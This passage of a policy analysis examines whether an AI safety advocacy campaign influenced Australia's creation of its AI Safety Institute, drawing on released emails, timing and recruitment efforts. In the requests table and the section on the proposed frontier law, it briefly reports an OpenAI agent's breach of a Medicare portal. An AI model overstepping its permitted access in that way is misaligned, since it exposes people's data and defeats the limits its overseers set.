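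There are other explanations besides the campaign. Ayres and Charlton had replaced Ed Husic, who cared more about binding rules. The government had dropped those rules and needed something to put in the safety part of its National AI Plan. The Department was already working with foreign institutes, and the Business Council wanted an Australian one. Any of these could explain why Australia got an institute, why it got one in 2025, or why it took the form it did. The campaign may have mattered for only one of those three outcomes.

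### The emails with Charlton's office

The best evidence of contact is a set of emails between Good Ancestors and Charlton's office. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released them under freedom of information law with most of the names blacked out.

In August 2025 Good Ancestors offered to discuss a new report with Simon Writer, who headed the Department's Technology and Digital Policy Division and later cleared the November briefing on the Institute. The report tested how existing regulators would cope with specific AI threats. It is probably the one publicised in Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, which argued that voluntary safeguards were inadequate for risks as severe as biological weapons. By 3 October the charity had had what it called a "helpful conversation" with the Department. Ayres later said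 that work on the Institute had taken "the last few months", so the advocates were talking to the right officials at about the time the Institute was being developed. The emails do not show whether they discussed an institute in that conversation.

Good Ancestors did not appear to think it was winning. In the same October email, it complained that Treasury's review of AI and consumer law had used a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture as an example of AI risk.

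On 5 November the charity and CivAI, an American group that demonstrates how people can misuse AI, held a breakfast session at Parliament House that included a bioweapons scenario. Charlton attended and, according to Good Ancestors, said he was keen to hear more from it while the government developed the National AI Plan. On 17 November the charity asked his office to include an institute and a system for reporting AI incidents in the plan. Three days later it met one of his staff, and that afternoon it sent a proposal for an institute that it had drafted with the Gradient Institute about a year earlier.

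By then it was too late to affect the decision, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was already supplying Ayres's office with publicity material for the announcement. On 21 November someone at Good Ancestors wrote to Charlton's office that they had told a third person "we'll have to see what the National AI Plan says". This suggests that the charity did not yet know about the decision, though the writer may only have been discreet.

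At 8.27 on the morning of 24 November, a member of Charlton's staff asked whether Good Ancestors could talk that day. By 11.15 the charity had sent a quotation praising the idea of a "world-leading AI Safety Institute", in nearly the same words that Sadler used in the campaign's statement the next day. The office replied, "Fantastic, thanks heaps!" It had evidently chosen to tell the charity in advance and wanted its endorsement. Ministers often seek endorsements from supporters before an announcement, so the exchange shows that the office valued Good Ancestors' support, but not that the charity had persuaded anyone.

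The emails may also make Good Ancestors look more important than it was. They became public because someone asked for them, and similar correspondence with the Business Council, the unions or Microsoft does not appear to have been published, although all of them also had contact with government. The emails also come mainly from Charlton's office, although the decision belonged to Ayres and the Cabinet.

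### Whether Australia would have had an institute anyway

The UK, the United States and Japan already had institutes before the Seoul summit, and Canada, South Korea and Singapore had them by the end of 2024. These countries offer a rough test of Sadler's claim, which would be easier to believe if governments created institutes only where people campaigned for them.

Some of these governments were also under pressure from people worried about severe risks. In Canada, for example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had been warning politicians for some time. But Japan and Singapore are not known to have had anything like the Australian letters, scorecard and emails to candidates. In *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), the law firm HSF Kramer wrote that the Australian decision mirrored what other Seoul signatories had done.

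A government can therefore create an institute without a public campaign, which counts against Sadler's claim if he meant it literally. But most of the countries that moved early had reasons Australia lacked. The UK and South Korea hosted the summits, and the United States is home to most of the companies whose models the institutes test. Germany and Italy signed the same text at Seoul but had no national institutes a year later, so signing was not enough to produce one.

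Until November 2025 Australia was in the same position as those two. Unlike them, it had helped found the International Network, could not rely on the EU's AI Office, and had an organised campaign. Comparing three countries cannot separate the effects of these differences. Australia would probably have set up an institute eventually, because remaining a founding member of a network of institutes without one would have been awkward. But the government had gone a year without acting despite that awkwardness, and the advocates did more than anyone else to draw attention to it.

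The Department's interest also predates the campaign's election letter of March 2025. In November 2024 one of its deputy secretaries, Helen Wilson, opened a conference on AI safety. The Gradient Institute's *Inaugural AI Safety Forum* lists Sadler, Alexander Saeri and Kimberlee Weatherall on the organising committee. Also that November, Australia helped launch the International Network. Officials, researchers and campaigners were evidently mixing in a small circle, which makes it hard to say whose idea an institute was. An official could have heard about the British institute from a counterpart in London and also read Good Ancestors' proposal.

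By December 2025 the government had adopted the Business Council's position on both an institute and an AI Act, so the outcome was closer to what the Council wanted than to what the campaign wanted. That does not prove the Council influenced the government, which did not follow its advice to make the institute independent by statute and have industry share the cost.

The campaign probably played a less dramatic role than Sadler's account suggests. Once ministers had decided not to legislate, they needed a safety measure that did not require a bill and would not frighten investors. By then a written proposal, a white paper and Senate evidence had set out plans for an institute, which business, unions and safety campaigners could all welcome. Officials called it "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach" in their briefing, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the government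 was keeping a promise made at Seoul. On this account, the advocates kept the idea alive and respectable until the government had a use for it, but they also benefited from the loss of the guardrails they had campaigned to keep.

### Why the decision came in 2025

Australia adopted the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, 18 months before the announcement, so ministers cannot use it to explain the timing. Something must have changed in between.

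The campaign has a similar difficulty, because it was asking for an institute for most of that time. In January 2025 the charity Good Ancestors argued in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* to Treasury that an institute would reduce severe risks, speed up the adoption of safe AI and help Australia win a share of the market for testing and assurance. It put the value of AI to Australia at between $45 billion and $600 billion a year by 2030, a range too wide to be of much use to Treasury. The March budget appears to have contained no money for an institute, and Labor took no position on one before the May election.

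Australians for AI Safety delivered its letter to Ayres on 14 May 2025, his first day in the job, and he announced the Institute a little over six months later. His predecessor, Husic, had received much the same request for at least nine months without acting on it. Because the campaign's effort was fairly constant, the arrival of Ayres and Charlton better explains the timing. The campaign may still have succeeded with the new ministers because they were more receptive. They had not spent two years on guardrails, and Charlton, at least, attended a breakfast about bioweapons.

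On 25 November Ayres would not name a figure, but a week later he announced the National AI Plan with a "$29.9 million commitment" to the Institute. Governments do not normally publish such a figure until the finance department has agreed the costs, which usually takes weeks. The government therefore probably made its decision before Good Ancestors' meeting of 20 November, and perhaps before the breakfast of 5 November. If the advocates influenced it, they did so earlier, through the conversations of August and September or through the material they had been sending since 2024.

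The late November timing can be explained without the campaign. Ayres had promised the National AI Plan by the end of the year, National AI Week gave him an audience, and the December budget update was the next chance to announce the money. Officials also noted that the International Network was meeting in San Diego on 4 and 5 December, where Australia's delegates would now have an institute to talk about.

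Press coverage does little to explain the timing. Information Age reported that the announcement "follows years of advocacy" by experts, industry bodies and politicians. The advocacy did come first, but the reporter did not claim that it caused the decision.

### Requests and outcomes

Many people wanted some kind of institute, but fewer wanted a particular mission or type of leader, so the advocates' influence should be easier to detect in those details.

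| What the campaign wanted | Outcome by November 2026 | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An Australian AI safety institute | Announced in November 2025, open since June 2026 | Foreign examples, business support, the need for a safety measure without new law |
| An AI Act with mandatory guardrails | Guardrails dropped; a narrower law for frontier companies proposed, but no bill published | The OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal |
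| A mission centred on frontier risks | Partly: the formal goals also cover present harms, but frontier work has had more attention | The British partnership and the skills of the recruits |
| A leader with standing among AI companies | No: Kate Conroy came from government and defence | The Department's preference for someone who could deal with agencies |
| Funding to attract scarce specialists, with Britain as the benchmark | No: $29.9 million over four years | Ordinary budget limits; Canada spends about as much per person |
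| A part in the International Network | Yes, as a founding member since November 2024 | The government joined a year before it had an institute |

The table alone cannot show influence, partly because the campaign chose its two main requests carefully. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, the organisers said they had "calibrated" the requests to what Australian politics would realistically allow. This was sensible campaigning, but a group that asks only for what a government might do anyway will often get it, whether or not the group has any influence. Membership of the network is the extreme case, since Australia was already a member.

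The refusals do not prove that the campaign failed, either. Michael Noetel and Saeri set out their conditions about leadership, money and mission on 25 November, after the government had settled most of the design. Ministers may also have given the advocates an institute partly to refuse them an AI Act, in which case the campaign had some effect but got less than it wanted.

The proposed law for frontier companies is closer to what the advocates wanted than anything the government offered in 2025, but an incident explains it much better than the campaign does. In *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, Mayger (2026) reported for Bloomberg that news of the OpenAI breach had brought AI safety to the fore in September. Good Ancestors had asked Charlton's office for mandatory incident reporting ten months earlier, but the government proposed it only after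 a company had failed to report an incident.

Good Ancestors' proposal for an institute can be compared with another request in the emails, which it made to the same office on the same afternoon. The charity wanted Australia to require safety screening of imported synthetic DNA, which means checking orders for genetic sequences that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. It said the government could do this at no cost under existing biosecurity powers, and suggested wording for the National AI Plan. Charlton's staffer followed up the request with the Department.

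The plan mentioned that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group on AI and synthetic biology, but it did not require screening. Good Ancestors later wrote that it was "excited that this made it into the plan", although by its own account the group already existed. In May 2026 more than 125 people, including Sadler, Noetel, Toby Ord and Kate Chaney, signed a letter asking the agriculture minister for the same screening. Access and a cheap, detailed proposal were evidently not enough when the government had no pressing reason of its own to act. This makes it more likely that the government's own needs were also decisive in the case of the Institute.

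### Signs of influence on the design

The basic design came from abroad. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres told a Senate Estimates hearing in 2026 that the government was "carefully and deliberately" setting up the Institute much like the British and Canadian ones, which also sit inside government departments. Sadler had asked for "the UK model" in 2024, but the UK's institute was the first and best known, and officials who met its staff through the network could learn about it without campaigners.

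A feature that appeared only in the advocates' proposal would be better evidence of their influence. The closest example is the Institute's early interest in AI agents. When Good Ancestors sent its proposal to Charlton's office, it said that a year earlier it and the Gradient Institute had identified agents as a gap in foreign institutes' work that an Australian body could help to fill. The Institute's first publication, in August 2026, was a report by Gradient on interacting agents.

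This suggests the advocates had some influence, but it probably came through Gradient. The Department was already paying Gradient for research on agents before it had an institute, so it could have chosen Gradient again without reading the proposal. Agents were also becoming the obvious subject for anyone testing AI models. Good Ancestors admitted that other institutes had since partly filled the gap.

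The Institute's hiring may also reflect the campaign's influence. Paul Salmon, who signed the campaign's March 2025 letter, joined in July 2026 as the Institute's Safety Science Research Lead, according to Charlton. In his statement of support, Salmon had called for both an institute and an AI Act, saying that Australia was "fast losing the opportunity" to make AI safe. His appointment put a supporter of the campaign's aims in a senior research role. But he is a well-known professor of human factors and safety, the study of how people and technology work together and fail, so the Department had good reason to hire him regardless of the letter. His field is also fairly different from testing models for weapons knowledge, which was closer to what Saeri had in mind.

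Charlton also said the team included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. These staff come closer than Conroy to having the standing with AI companies that Noetel had asked for.

Charlton's language changed as well. In November 2025 he and Ayres gave deepfakes and online stalking as their examples of harm. By July 2026 he was talking about dangerous biological knowledge and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, as the advocates had for three years. He may have learnt some of this from them. By then he also had the institute to brief him, new agreements with Britain and Canada, and an audience of AI safety researchers at a forum whose first organising committee had included Sadler and Saeri.

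### Helping the Institute to recruit

The advocates had a more direct role after the announcement, when the Department needed staff it did not know how to reach. On 9 December 2025 Good Ancestors told Charlton's office that it had contacted AI safety specialists at leading companies, universities, charities and other countries' institutes, and had received almost 150 replies. It attached a three-page summary of what would persuade them to join or deter them, and planned to send it to the Department and Ayres's office too. It warned that these people "aren't browsing APS jobs", the Australian Public Service jobs website, so the government would need some direct connection to them. Cyber Daily reported the results the following month, giving the number of respondents as 139.

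Good Ancestors then promoted the vacancies itself. Besides the two online sessions for applicants, it offered individual help with problems such as a partner's visa, the cost of moving back to Australia, or uncertainty about security clearances. Its pitch drew heavily on effective altruism, which asks people to consider what would happen if somebody else took the job. The charity argued that Britain and the United States already had a steady supply of AI safety researchers and Australia did not, so a good Australian applicant would make more difference at home, where the next-best candidate was likely to be much weaker.

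The charity told applicants that it had no formal relationship with the Institute, was not promoting the jobs for the government, and was giving its own opinions. That seems accurate, but the informal relationship was close. In the December email, Good Ancestors thanked Charlton's office for keeping it "looped in" on the Institute. The office thanked it for telling experts around the world about the jobs, and noted that it was now in direct touch with the Department.

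It isn't clear how much difference this made. Neither the Department nor Good Ancestors appears to have published how many applicants came through the charity, or how many of them got jobs. The Department let people work from anywhere in Australia, which would have suited specialists who didn't want to live in Canberra, but it may have planned this before it saw the survey. An outside group that helps find staff can shape an institute more than one that writes letters to ministers, because early recruits choose the projects and hire later staff. The charity's help also means that the applicants probably included a disproportionate number of people who already shared its worries about catastrophe. The public service's selection rules limit this effect, because the Department had to choose on merit from everyone who applied.

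### Pressure in 2026

The campaign's allies had little success in getting the Institute more money. Chaney called for up to $100 million a year in April 2026. Soon after Conroy's appointment, David Pocock asked Ayres at the Estimates hearing why the Institute had so much less funding than its counterparts in Britain and Canada, and why the government had not announced that Conroy would lead it. Pocock said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI. Ayres answered that the Institute had received "substantial investment" and would get stronger over time. In July the ADM+S Centre asked whether the budget was enough, given how fast AI was developing. The budget does not appear to have increased as a result, and the parliamentary committee on AI was still recommending an increase in November.

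Other groups used more ordinary methods. Two synods of the Uniting Church joined Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and Global Shield, which works on catastrophic risks, in a campaign to send Ayres postcards and emails. The Uniting Church in Australia Queensland Synod advertised the campaign to its members. PauseAI (2026), whose supporters want to halt development of the most powerful AI, emailed every Liberal MP and senator about the risk of extinction. It was also asking MPs to sign a statement on superintelligence, which goes well beyond asking for an advisory institute.

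Good Ancestors moved on to copyright, where it was more useful to the government. In March 2026 it wrote a short brief for MPs and journalists on why AI companies wanted to build in Australia. It told Charlton's office that the companies had the stronger arguments for a copyright exemption, provided the government dealt with the main risks. The charity called this "a slightly uncomfortable landing" because it usually asks for more regulation.

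In a paper in May, Good Ancestors proposed a permit that would let companies train AI in Australia if they paid a fee, gave rights holders a practical way to opt out and met the government's expectations for data centres. A separate public fund would support Australian creators. Charlton's staff arranged a meeting about the paper and then introduced the charity to the Attorney-General's office. By then Good Ancestors also belonged to the government's reference group on copyright and AI. The charity clearly had standing with ministers by mid-2026, but this is poor evidence that it influenced the decision on the Institute, because it may have gained that standing by being publicly right about the Institute and helping to staff it.

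### Records that could settle the question

The most useful missing document is probably the briefing the Department prepared for its new minister in May 2025. Australian departments write these briefs after every election and often release parts of them on request. If officials recommended an institute to Ayres before he read the campaign's letter, the Department's own planning would become the leading explanation. If the brief did not mention one, somebody must have suggested it to him between May and November, and the advocates would be among the likely candidates.

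The blacked-out parts of the November briefing could help answer the same question, as could the list of interested groups that the Department drew up for Ayres's office. The list would show whether officials counted Good Ancestors as an interested group or whether only Charlton's staff did.

Australian federal ministers do not routinely publish their diaries, but people can request them under freedom of information law. Ayres's diary from May to November 2025 would show whom he met, including any meetings with the campaign or the Business Council. His correspondence records would show how many letters and postcards about AI safety arrived before the decision. The campaign's claim depends heavily on the people who contacted MPs, and there is no public count of them.

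Only the Cabinet papers are likely to contain the alternatives that ministers considered and the reasons they recorded. The National Archives normally opens Cabinet records after 20 years, so those from 2025 should become available in 2046. They may still not mention the campaign, because a Cabinet submission sets out the case for a decision and seldom records who first suggested it. Researchers could find out much sooner by asking Husic, Ayres and their former advisers.
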